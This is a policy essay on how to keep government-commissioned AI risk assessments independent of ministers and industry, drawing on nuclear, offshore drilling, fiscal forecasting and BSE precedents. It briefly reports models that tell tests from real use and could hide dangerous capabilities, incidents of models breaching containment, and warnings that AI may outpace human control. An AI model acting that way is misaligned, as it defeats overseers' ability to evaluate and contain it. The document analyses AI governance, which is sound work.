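# Protecting independence in government-commissioned AI risk assessments

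## What these assessments are and what independence means

In a government-commissioned AI risk assessment, scientists judge what AI systems can do and what harm may follow. The commissioner is the government or intergovernmental body that orders the work and expects to use it. The assessor is the person, panel or institute that weighs the evidence and writes the findings. Much of the current system dates from November 2023, when the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and set up an institute to test AI models.

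Governments commission these assessments because they have to make decisions about a technology whose dangers are hard to judge from inside a ministry. The British minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that the institute's role is to build an evidence base on the risks for government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve fast while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. A minister can learn from an assessment what researchers know at the time of the decision and how sure they are, although this doesn't resolve the dilemma.

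A government that commissions an assessment usually cares what it finds. Governments have their own stakes in AI, and *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the paper with which DSIT (then the science and technology ministry) launched the British institute, declared the government "determined to seize these opportunities". Governments also have more ordinary motives for preferring some findings. Gottstein and Matz (2007), in *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice*, observe that most politicians listen to scientific advice only when it agrees with plans they already have. Advice may be unwelcome because it calls for unpopular measures before an election, or because the opposition championed it first.

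### Three kinds of assessment, five bodies

A government may commission a synthesis, a model test or standing advice. A synthesis is a report on published research. Its writers run no experiments, and outside scientists can check its conclusions against the same papers. A model test is an experiment on a particular AI system, often a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Some tests take place before the developer releases the model, which is called pre-deployment testing. Readers of a test usually have to take more on trust, since they cannot examine an unreleased model. Experts who give standing advice to a regulator remain on call, and they may produce a warning or a list of questions that the public never sees.

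The International AI Safety Report is a synthesis requested by the countries at Bletchley. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to deliver it. The UK government has agreed to provide the secretariat, which organises the work and manages the drafts, until the participating countries settle on a long-term international home (UK government, 2025). More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition, which contains no policy recommendations and is not binding.

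The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) also works by synthesis. The UN General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, and appointed its 40 experts in February 2026. They first met in person in Madrid that April and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel can inform governments but cannot require them or any company to do anything.

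The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has over 100 technical staff, who test models and evaluate the risks of AI to national security and public safety. Ten other countries have set up similar organisations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on the goodwill of the leading laboratories. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release.

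The American counterpart is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and by autumn 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The latest name follows an executive order by President Trump that renames AI "super intelligence" across the government, as Dinner (2026) reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. CAISSI tests American models under voluntary agreements and also assesses foreign ones. Its brief, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

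The scientific panel under the EU's AI Act advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose AI, and alerts it to systemic risks. The panel's members took up their posts in June 2026 in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for a state or an employer. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that, after a special meeting on 9 October, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models had breached containment. Of the five bodies, this one is closest to legal enforcement, though the AI Office holds the enforcement powers.

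### Formal and actual independence

Each of these bodies, or its sponsor, describes its work as rigorous, independent or both. Formal independence is set out in the rules, while actual independence is the assessor's ability to reach and publish unwelcome findings. Political scientists drew much the same distinction for regulatory agencies and tried to measure both kinds.

*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes measures of formal independence and of independence in practice. The formal measure covers statutory rules on how long an agency's head serves, who appoints and can dismiss that person, where the budget comes from, and who can overturn a decision. The practical measure covers conduct, including how often people move between the agency and politics, how partisan the nominations are, and how much politicians influence the budget. Across 16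 European agencies, formal independence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in actual independence from politicians. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, and Sweden's was less.

That result is easy to overread, because it covers only sixteen agencies and the estimated effect of the formal rules (0.37, with a standard error of 0.43) is so imprecise that the data fit either no effect or a very large one. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used the appointment of chief executives as a proxy for political influence on Western European agencies, and concluded that formal independence does help to determine actual independence. Together, the two studies suggest that good rules make actual independence more likely but don't guarantee it. One contributor to The Regulatory Review's *The Semi-Autonomous Administrative State*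 (2019) recommends looking beyond the formal rules to how agencies operate in practice.

It also matters whom the assessor is independent of. Gilardi and Maggetti score an agency's independence from politicians separately from its independence from the firms it regulates, and AI assessments need the same distinction. UK AISI works inside government and depends on companies for access to the models it tests. A law compelling companies to give access would end much of that dependence, but it would not make the institute more independent of ministers.

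Experts also bring prior views. A researcher who has argued for a decade that AI may escape human control, or that this fear is unfounded, has a reputation at stake in the answer, even if they have no financial interest and face no political pressure. Rules on dismissal and disclosure do little to address this problem. The usual remedy is to choose experts who disagree with one another and publish their disagreements.

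The practical test for each body in the following chapters is therefore whether it could reach and publish a finding its commissioner dislikes, and what it would lose by doing so. The loss could be a budget, a job, access to the next model or the next commission. Even a finding that some risk is small can be unwelcome, because it may embarrass a government that has staked its reputation on AI safety. A record without disputes proves little, because the assessor may have freely agreed with the government or may have learned what to leave out.

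### The eight control points

A control point is a stage of an assessment at which someone other than the assessor can change, delay or stop it. There are eight, roughly in the order in which an assessment meets them:

1. **Location:** which organisation houses the assessor, and what else that organisation does.
2. **Questions:** who writes the terms of reference, the statement of what the assessor is to examine and what to leave out.
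3. **Selection:** who picks the experts.
4. **Dismissal:** who can remove them, and on what grounds.
5. **Money:** who pays, for how long and on what conditions.
6. **Evidence:** which models, data and documents the assessor gets to see.
7. **Text:** who can alter the findings.
8. **Release:** who decides whether and when the public reads them.

The International AI Safety Report is a convenient example to follow through all eight, because its commissioner set out the rules for the first edition in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024).

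UK AISI, part of the government that commissioned the report, housed the secretariat from the start. For the 2026 edition, it shared the work with Mila, a research institute in Quebec to which Bengio belongs. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that responsibility for UK AISI would pass to the Cabinet Office, together with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector.

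The rules give the Chair the final decision about scope, within a general mandate to assess the capabilities and risks of advanced AI and to stay neutral on policy. In 2026, after what he describes as extensive consultation, Bengio used that authority to narrow the report to "emerging risks" at the frontier. This excluded bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered. UK AISI's work has a similar limit, but a minister announced it rather than a scientist. Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) contains the minister's statement to Parliament that the institute's work does not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". Neither document shows that one limit led to the other.

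Britain chose Bengio, who chose the writers and senior advisers with the secretariat's advice. Governments nominated the members of an Expert Advisory Panel. Gottstein and Matz warn that governments' appointments to the expert bodies of environmental treaties are unregulated, and that appointees can follow their government's political line. The panel's members can only advise, which limits the harm they could do by following that line.

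The written rules set no fixed term for the Chair, no grounds for removal and no budget. In early 2025 the British government confirmed that Bengio would continue as Chair for that year. Such an arrangement works well only until someone is dissatisfied, because it offers no protection after that. The commissioner could interfere without dismissing anyone, by moving the secretariat's staff to other work.

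The evidence consists of existing literature, some of it not peer-reviewed. This protects the writers, since no ministry can withhold a published paper from them. But they also depend on what companies and testing institutes choose to publish, and on how good the tests are. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. By contrast, a testing body such as UK AISI can produce evidence that nobody else has, but only if a company gives it access.

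The Chair's authority is strongest over the report's text. The advisory panel meets at least twice and comments on drafts, but the Chair decides where its members cannot agree, and those who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government named the IPCC, the intergovernmental climate panel, as an inspiration for these principles, but did not copy its practice of having government delegates approve a summary line by line. The secretariat also influences the text, though less visibly, by collating the panel's comments, coordinating the edits that follow, and advising the Chair on making the report suitable for a policy audience. Reviewers from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also commented on the 2026 draft.

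The rules are less clear about who controls the release date. They give the Chair the last word on scope, the choice of writers, and content, but don't list the date of publication. The procedures set a timetable, with one version due in the second quarter of 2024 and another in the fourth. The versions appeared in May 2024 and January 2025. The 2026 edition came out in time for a summit in India, with forewords by a British and an Indian minister.

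This assessment does well on that test in the short run. Bengio could write an unwelcome sentence, and the procedures would not allow any official to remove it. The consequences would come later, when the next edition needed a chair, staff and a host institution.

### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

Research on science advice gives a reason to doubt that an assessor should stand as far from government as possible. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied how expert knowledge reaches decision-makers in fields as different as American water management, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They found that information has to be credible, legitimate and salient to its audience at the same time. It is credible if the audience thinks it scientifically sound, legitimate if the audience thinks the process fair and attentive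 to the interests of those affected, and salient if it bears on a choice the audience faces and arrives in time.

A serious failure on any one of these can make an assessment ineffective, even if it does well on the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that had little interest for the parties to the biodiversity treaty, its main audience, and they largely ignored it. Participants from developing countries questioned the legitimacy of the early IPCC because the process included too few of their scientists and perspectives. The framework is also used well beyond environmental policy. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, for example, applies a version of it to health advice.

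Distance from government tends to raise credibility because most readers cannot check the science. They judge it "by proxy", as Cash and colleagues put it, looking at who took part, which organisation ran the process, and whether interests seem to have decided the result. Excluding politicians removes one obvious ground for suspicion. But politicians know which decision is coming, when it is due, and which options are still open. Scientists who never speak to them may answer a question nobody in office is asking, or answer the right one too late. Cash and colleagues describe this as a frequent but not inevitable result of isolation.

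UK AISI illustrates the opposite arrangement. Until the end of September 2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This was excellent for relevance, since the institute's findings could easily reach the person who could act on them. But it was a problem for credibility, which in this sense depends on the audience. There is no sign that Leung distorted a finding to suit the government, but an outsider who distrusts the government has little reason to separate the two roles.

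Assessors need not keep the same distance from government at every stage. The organisers of the US National Assessment of climate change first brought regional groups together to help set the agenda, which made the work more relevant and more legitimate. They then left the analysis to a more select group of experts to make it credible. Similarly, a minister can help frame the question for an AI risk assessment without taking part in answering it.

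## Separating risk assessment from the promotion of AI

The officials who assess the risks of AI often work for a department that also promotes it. This double mandate can bias an assessment without anyone giving an improper order.

Suppose that government scientists find that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, while their colleagues are negotiating a large investment by the company that built it. Both groups answer to the same superior, who may ask for another month of tests before anyone else sees the result. They also share a budget, so safety research competes with projects that bring jobs. Officials who hope to move to the investment team have a reason not to annoy its members. If a minister has already called the technology safe, a contrary finding from the minister's own staff is especially embarrassing. Few people in this position would falsify a result. They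 are more likely to model a milder accident or decide that the work isn't ready to publish, and a reasonable person could defend either choice.

### Nuclear power and offshore drilling

In 1954 Congress passed a law requiring the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage commercial nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work, writes in its *History* that the AEC tried to protect the public without "imposing excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry".

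The AEC's treatment of its own accident studies shows how hard this was. In 1957 it published an estimate by Brookhaven National Laboratory that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. It asked for an update in 1964, when utilities were planning much larger reactors, and the new estimates ran as high as 45,000 deaths. The AEC's chairman told Congress in 1965 that the damage could be substantially worse than previously estimated, but the agency withheld the figures, and the public learned of them only in 1973. The update assumed that the safety systems had failed and could not establish how likely that was, which was a scientific reason to withhold it, but the AEC had published the 1957 study despite the same weakness.

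The AEC's promotional side also controlled the money for safety research. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, gave priority to the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. The regulators depended on Shaw's division for experiments on emergency cooling. In small-scale tests around 1970, the cooling water failed to reach the model core. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the AEC's own specialists testified that they doubted the agency's cooling standards.

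The AEC first tried to solve the problem internally. It gave the regulators a separate director in 1961 and a separate location in 1963, but regulation and development still reported to the same commissioners. By 1973 the commission itself was asking Congress to separate the two by law. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and the two successor agencies began work on 19 January 1975, as Wellock and Boyle (2025) record in their official history. The NRC took over safety, and an energy research agency took over development.

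The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited a large study of reactor risk, whose summary compared the danger to the public with that from meteorites. Outside reviewers criticised the summary, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement. An agency that also had to promote the industry would have found that harder to do. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the promotional philosophy of the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), still influenced the NRC. Many of the regulators had come from the AEC, and the act of Congress that separated regulation from promotion hadn't changed how they worked.

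The principle became international law in the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994. Article 8(2) requires each country to take appropriate steps to ensure "an effective separation" between the functions of the regulator and those of any organisation concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy. The article doesn't require a separate ministry. Each government decides which steps are appropriate, and the other parties can question its decisions at review meetings.

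Japan was already a party when it created its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) in 2001 and placed it inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials rotated between NISA and the rest of the ministry. In 2007 a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency judged NISA effectively independent of the ministry's energy-policy arm, though it suggested the law could make this clearer. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

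Japan's parliament appointed a ten-member inquiry into the Fukushima nuclear accident. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, published by the National Diet of Japan in July 2012, called the accident "manmade" and the regulators' independence "a mockery". It found that NISA, the regulator, and TEPCO, the plant's owner, had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut all power to the site, but TEPCO hadn't acted and NISA hadn't made it act. *A manmade accident*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that after 900 hours of hearings the inquiry described their relationship as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the company it oversees.

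Moving NISA out of the ministry might not have been enough. Japan had a second safety body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, in the Cabinet Office. The inquiry found that this commission had told the utilities they need not prepare for a long power failure, and had then asked them to write the justification. The commission was not responsible for promoting the nuclear industry, but it relied on the utilities for expertise, much as today's AI testers rely on the companies whose models they test.

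Japan replaced both bodies in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry, and restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In November 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first such refusal, and the government wanted more reactors running at the time.

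In the US offshore oil industry, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the seabed to companies, collected their royalties and regulated the safety of their rigs. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, which was drilling a well for BP, killed 11 workers. Millions of barrels of oil escaped over 87 days. In 2007 an MMS environmental study had estimated the likely size of a large spill at 4,600 barrels, and in 2009 the agency had exempted BP's plan for the well from a detailed environmental review.

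The presidential commission on the spill concluded in *Deep Water* (2011) that revenue had come to outweigh safety at the agency. Some employees' bonuses depended on meeting deadlines for leases and approvals. Staff also reported that managers had changed or played down scientists' findings on environmental damage to get plans approved faster. By October 2011 the Interior Department had split the agency into three, for leasing, safety and revenue, all still within the department. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, found that the safety bureau, though no longer responsible for revenue, still had long-standing weaknesses in investigation and enforcement.

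Inquiries examine agencies that fail, such as these or the British agriculture ministry in the BSE ("mad cow") crisis, so they cannot show how often a double mandate does harm. From 1958 to 1996, the US Federal Aviation Administration had a legal duty both to promote air travel and to keep it safe, and flying became much safer during that time. One likely reason is that crashes are immediate and public, and scare away the customers that promoters want. A double mandate is probably more dangerous where the damage is rare, delayed or hard to trace, as it is for several of the harms that AI assessors study.

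### Evidence from economic forecasts

Economic forecasting offers a better test, because there are many countries to compare and each forecast can eventually be checked against the outcome. A finance ministry that forecasts high growth and tax revenue can promise more spending without admitting to a larger deficit. Researchers measure the resulting bias by subtracting the outcome from the forecast and averaging over many years. An honest forecaster's errors go in both directions and should roughly cancel out.

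*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), by the Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel, compared governments' budget forecasts with the outcomes in 33 countries. On average, governments forecast a budget balance that was better than the outcome by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The error was larger in booms. Some of it may be innocent, since everyone finds recessions hard to foresee. But Frankel also found more optimism among eurozone governments, which had another reason to be optimistic because they had agreed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. A 2013 paper by Frankel and Jesse Schreger showed that governments already over that limit were especially likely to forecast a rapid improvement that did not come.

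Chile was an exception. Its finance ministry must base the budget on estimates of trend growth and the long-run price of copper, and since the early 2000s panels of outside experts have supplied both. Frankel found no excess optimism in Chile's official forecasts, even in the boom of 2002 to 2007. The ministry still prepares the budget, but it no longer controls the two assumptions it was most tempted to make too optimistic. One country is weak evidence, and Chile's politicians may have accepted the panels because they already wanted to be careful.

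Most rich countries now have a fiscal council, a public body that checks or produces official forecasts. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2019) found that budget forecasts were more accurate and less optimistic in countries with a council than in those without one, but described this evidence as tentative. Debrun and Kinda had earlier found that merely having a council made no clear difference to a country's budget balance. Results were better where the council had particular features, such as legal independence and a formal role in forecasting.

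A government that wants honest forecasts is also more likely to set up a council, so the council may get credit for honesty that the government already intended. A 2013 European Union rule partly solves this problem because it required all eurozone governments to use growth forecasts that an independent body had produced or endorsed. But the rule took effect as Europe was recovering from a debt crisis, and a recovery makes almost any forecaster look less optimistic.

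Institutional separation also has limits as a remedy. *Fiscal forecast errors* (Merola and Pérez, 2013) studied 15 European countries and found that forecasts by international bodies such as the European Commission had biases similar to those of national governments. It suggested that these bodies relied on information from the governments and so reproduced some of their bias. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, created in 2010 to take forecasting out of the Treasury, had no election to win but still overestimated productivity growth year after year until 2017.

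This research supports separation. The effect seems real but is hard to quantify, and it seems to depend on whether the independent body controls the important assumptions and has its own information. In AI risk assessment, an optimistic bias could last much longer before anyone measured it, because nobody publishes the true risk of a model a year later.

### Governments' stakes in AI

Governments develop, invest in, buy and promote AI at the same time, so they have more ways to gain from it than the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had from nuclear power.

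The US government does all four. Under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, the Department of Energy is building an AI platform for scientific research with the national laboratories and private companies. NIST (2026) announced in August that it had joined through its Centers for AI in Manufacturing and Critical Infrastructure, so the agency that houses America's model testers now also contributes to a national programme to accelerate AI. The government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell advanced chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds, which somewhat resembles an oil royalty. The stated aim of American AI policy is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (Hendrix, 2026).

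A government's stake in AI can also make it want a harsh finding. The Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025, but by February 2026 it was in an open dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of the company's models. An assessor in that government might as easily feel pressure to find Anthropic's models dangerous as to find them safe.

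Britain's stakes are smaller but similar. According to Parallel Parliament, a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the government was putting £500 million directly into British AI firms through its sovereign AI fund, and £1.1 billion into a plan for AI hardware. The Sovereign AI unit, which the government set up to strengthen the country's AI industry, also makes agreements with foreign developers. Its agreement with Anthropic covered the use of AI in public services and scientific research. The government announced the agreement on 14 February 2025, when it also changed the "Safety" in UK AISI's name to "Security", according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). The government signed memoranda with OpenAI that July and Google DeepMind in December. UK AISI tests the models of all three companies, and the government wants their investment, products and cooperation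 with the tests.

### CAISI in the Commerce Department

America's AI testing centre is part of NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce, whose mission is economic growth. The Biden administration announced the centre in November 2023, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. It took its present name, CAISSI, after Trump's "super intelligence" order of 29 September 2026.

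The 2025 renaming also changed the centre's tasks. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists testing models for security risks and serving as industry's main point of contact with the government. The centre must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help "ensure US dominance of international AI standards". The NIST page for CAISSI keeps both of these duties but changes "AI" to "SI".

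These duties can conflict. If the centre found that a leading American model was dangerous, a European regulator could cite the finding to justify the regulation that the centre is supposed to resist. The conflict also affects the centre's assessments of Chinese models, such as its 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A department that wants American technology to win benefits when the centre finds that a rival's model is weak or insecure. Such a finding may well be correct, but a sceptical reader abroad can't tell from the centre's position whether it would have published the opposite.

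In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models, and the company took them offline. A government might keep a testing centre to inform this sort of decision. Lutnick signed the letter imposing the controls, and CAISI was two levels down in the same department. Yet Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre as only peripherally involved. Its staff seem to have tested one of the models days earlier, and officials reportedly briefed its head, Chris Fall, on the technical capabilities, but the tests had little apparent influence on the decision.

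The decision came out of a contest among people close to the president. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Amazon raised concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while other officials pushed for terms friendlier to industry. Fall held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to the models at the G7 summit. That April, the White House had removed Fall's predecessor, who had been in the job for four days.

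These accounts rely partly on anonymous officials, who may have reasons to exaggerate their own importance or play down someone else's. If the accounts are broadly right, the episode differs from the AEC and MMS cases in that nobody appears to have needed a particular test result from CAISI, because the people making the decision could make it without one.

### UK AISI at the centre of government

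UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 because the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished its ministry, DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) places AISI in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses Number 10. The same office contains an AI Taskforce, whose remit is to "transform public services and unlock growth and prosperity across the country".

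The move brought the institute closer to the Prime Minister without separating it from the promotion of AI. At DSIT, one director general, Ollie Ilott, had been responsible for both "AI opportunities" and the institute, according to the government's profile *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Ilott, who was also the institute's founding director, now leads the AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that some AI work went elsewhere, including AI adoption in the economy, which went to the business department. This moved part of the promotional work away from the institute, but public-sector adoption stayed close to it.

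The institute's leaders have often worked on both assessing AI's risks and promoting the technology. Henry de Zoete, its director since August 2026, was the government's Investment and AI Adviser from March until that month. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the job was to attract foreign investment and help British technology companies grow. Before taking that job, De Zoete had led the work to establish the institute in 2023. Jade Leung, the vice-chair, is also security adviser to the AI Taskforce. In the Cabinet Office announcement, the AI minister thanked Leung for earlier work as the Prime Minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer, mentioning both building up the institute and "establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK". These are areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres.

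Other leaders have different backgrounds. Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, worked on safety in the taskforce that became the institute and later helped to lead its research, according to the official biography *Nate Burnikell*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Adam Beaumont, de Zoete's predecessor, came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and returned there. Intelligence officials have little reason to flatter an AI company, but they may prefer to keep a vulnerability secret. The leaders' past and possible future employers therefore include the parts of government with the largest interest in the results, though none of this shows that any leader has altered a finding.

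### The case for staying inside

The best argument for this arrangement is that ministers listen. On 29 November 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) set out the institute's view of where AI was heading. It also said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). The next day, Burnham read a parliamentary committee the letter's conclusion that, unless something changes, AI may improve faster than people's "ability to oversee and control" it. He also read the directors' statement that they remained highly uncertain. Few outside scientists could get a head of government to read their warning in Parliament within a day.

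The letter was bad news for anyone promoting AI, but it wasn't clearly unwelcome to Burnham, who was seeking an international agreement on AI for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. A warning about loss of control helped make the case for one. The institute would face a harder test if it had to report that a company about to invest in Britain had an unsafe model, or that the civil service should stop using a product that the AI Taskforce was introducing.

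Being inside government also helps assessors get classified information, which they may need to test whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. UK AISI works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre and the defence ministry's scientists, and was one of the few organisations to test Mythos and Fable before release. But an assessor can be part of the state without belonging to a department that promotes AI. The NRC is a government agency whose staff hold security clearances, and it has no duty to promote nuclear power. The Office for Budget Responsibility sees the Treasury's tax plans before Parliament does.

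CAISI and UK AISI are both inside government, but their influence has differed greatly. Transformer notes that developers' published safety documents for Mythos, Fable and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. UK AISI has much more money and staff, which probably explains some of the gap. Its access to ministers may explain more, but that access depends on personal relationships and on a Prime Minister who is interested in AI. Being in the department that signed the export controls did not give CAISI a comparable role.

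An institute that works closely with ministers can serve other audiences less well. In September 2026 a committee of the UK Parliament complained that UK AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, and had then offered a date when members would be away. The cause may have been ordinary disorganisation during a government reshuffle, but the committee needed the institute's evidence for an inquiry into AI and work and had no easy way to get it elsewhere.

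Separation can also make an agency too cautious, because a regulator takes the blame for accidents but gets no credit for benefits such as cheap electricity. Critics of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have said for years that this happened there. Congress told the agency in 2024 to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 Trump ordered a broader overhaul, complaining that the agency tried to protect Americans from remote risks without regard to the drawbacks. An AI assessor with no stake in growth could also become too cautious, particularly if its budget grew whenever it found something alarming. Excessive caution would be easier to correct in an assessor than in a regulator, because an assessor only reports the risks, and ministers can still decide that the benefits outweigh them.

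## Setting the questions and running the secretariat

A government can influence an assessment before the experts start work, by deciding what to ask them. It can also influence the assessment through the secretariat, which works on it every day, while the experts usually have other jobs and meet a few times a year. The secretariat's staff are often civil servants on loan from the department that ordered the assessment, and they expect to return there afterwards.

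### What a secretariat does

Suppose a government wants to know whether AI makes cyberattacks on hospitals more likely. The secretariat usually begins by drafting the terms of reference. If these cover "new kinds of attack", the experts may correctly report that there are few, but miss most of the danger because they never consider whether AI lets more criminals carry out the old kinds.

The staff then supply papers, and most experts start with these because no one can read everything on the subject. A secretariat in a hurry tends to choose documents that are short, clear and already to hand, such as AI companies' own safety reports. Officials may also know of evidence that they can't or would rather not share, and the experts can't ask for documents they don't know exist.

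The secretariat also sets the timetable, often by counting back from a summit or a minister's speech. An eight-week deadline rules out a twelve-week experiment. If reviewers get a long draft on Friday and must reply by Wednesday, most replies will come from organisations with staff to spare, including the largest AI companies.

Someone also has to record the meetings, and an accurate record can still omit members' concerns. The minutes might say that "members discussed the risk to older equipment" when four of the nine thought the risk serious. Anyone who read only the minutes would see nothing to follow up, and the next meeting would probably move on to another subject.

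Many secretariats also write the first draft, because the experts are busy and drafting is tedious. People who receive a draft tend to correct its sentences and are less likely to notice that a chapter is missing. The staff then decide which of the comments, perhaps several hundred, need the experts' attention and which they can settle themselves. Changing "likely" to "possible" can pass for copy-editing even though it weakens the finding. An official in the commissioning department can explain a comment to the staff in person, which may give it an advantage over one that a professor abroad submits on a form.

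Most of this is routine, necessary office work. A biased secretariat and an overworked one may leave similar records, so outsiders can rarely prove influence afterwards. The British inquiry into BSE is unusually informative because it obtained the government's internal papers.

### BSE and the agriculture ministry

BSE, or "mad cow disease", is a fatal brain disease that British cattle caught from feed containing the remains of other animals. People who ate infected beef could develop a human form, variant CJD, which has killed 178 people in Britain. Nobody knew this when the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) acknowledged the first cases in November 1986. MAFF's job was both to support farmers and the food industry and to protect the public from unsafe food. The government set up an inquiry under a judge, Lord Phillips, in January 1998. The inquiry heard from more than 600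 witnesses and published its report in October 2000 (BSE Inquiry, 2000).

For well over a year, MAFF had no outside advice on the danger to people because it didn't ask for any. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone report in *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000* that the ministry's chief vet warned the minister that publicity might lead to "hysterical demands for immediate, draconian Government measures". For part of 1987 officials restricted information about the disease even within the State Veterinary Service. They didn't tell the government's Chief Medical Officer, Sir Donald Acheson, until March 1988. By then ministers wanted him to support their decision to keep allowing visibly sick cattle into human food, but he insisted on an expert committee instead.

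The Southwood Working Party consisted of four scientists under the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood. Its terms of reference were broad, and the health department and MAFF each supplied a secretary. Any pressure on the group came in conversation. Southwood told the BSE inquiry that before the group started work, MAFF's most senior official, Sir Derek Andrews, said he hoped its recommendations would not increase public spending. Andrews disputed this and wrote that no record supported it, according to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998).

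The working party was firm at first. Its members were horrified to learn that cattle with symptoms, apart from their heads, were going into human food. On the day of their first meeting, 20 June 1988, they insisted that this stop and that farmers receive compensation. The agriculture minister had rejected the same proposal from MAFF officials in February, partly because of the cost and likely effect on exports.

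But the working party didn't recommend a general ban on eating the brains and other risky organs of apparently healthy cattle, some of which would also have been infected. Southwood explained in 1996 that the members had thought such a ban "a no-goer", because MAFF already found their proposals "pretty revolutionary". No official had to remove the recommendation, because the scientists had let their guess about what the ministry would accept influence what the public took to be purely scientific advice. MAFF introduced a ban in November 1989, nine months after the working party reported. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone cite an estimate that between mid-1988 and the end of 1989, people ate 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway through the incubation period.

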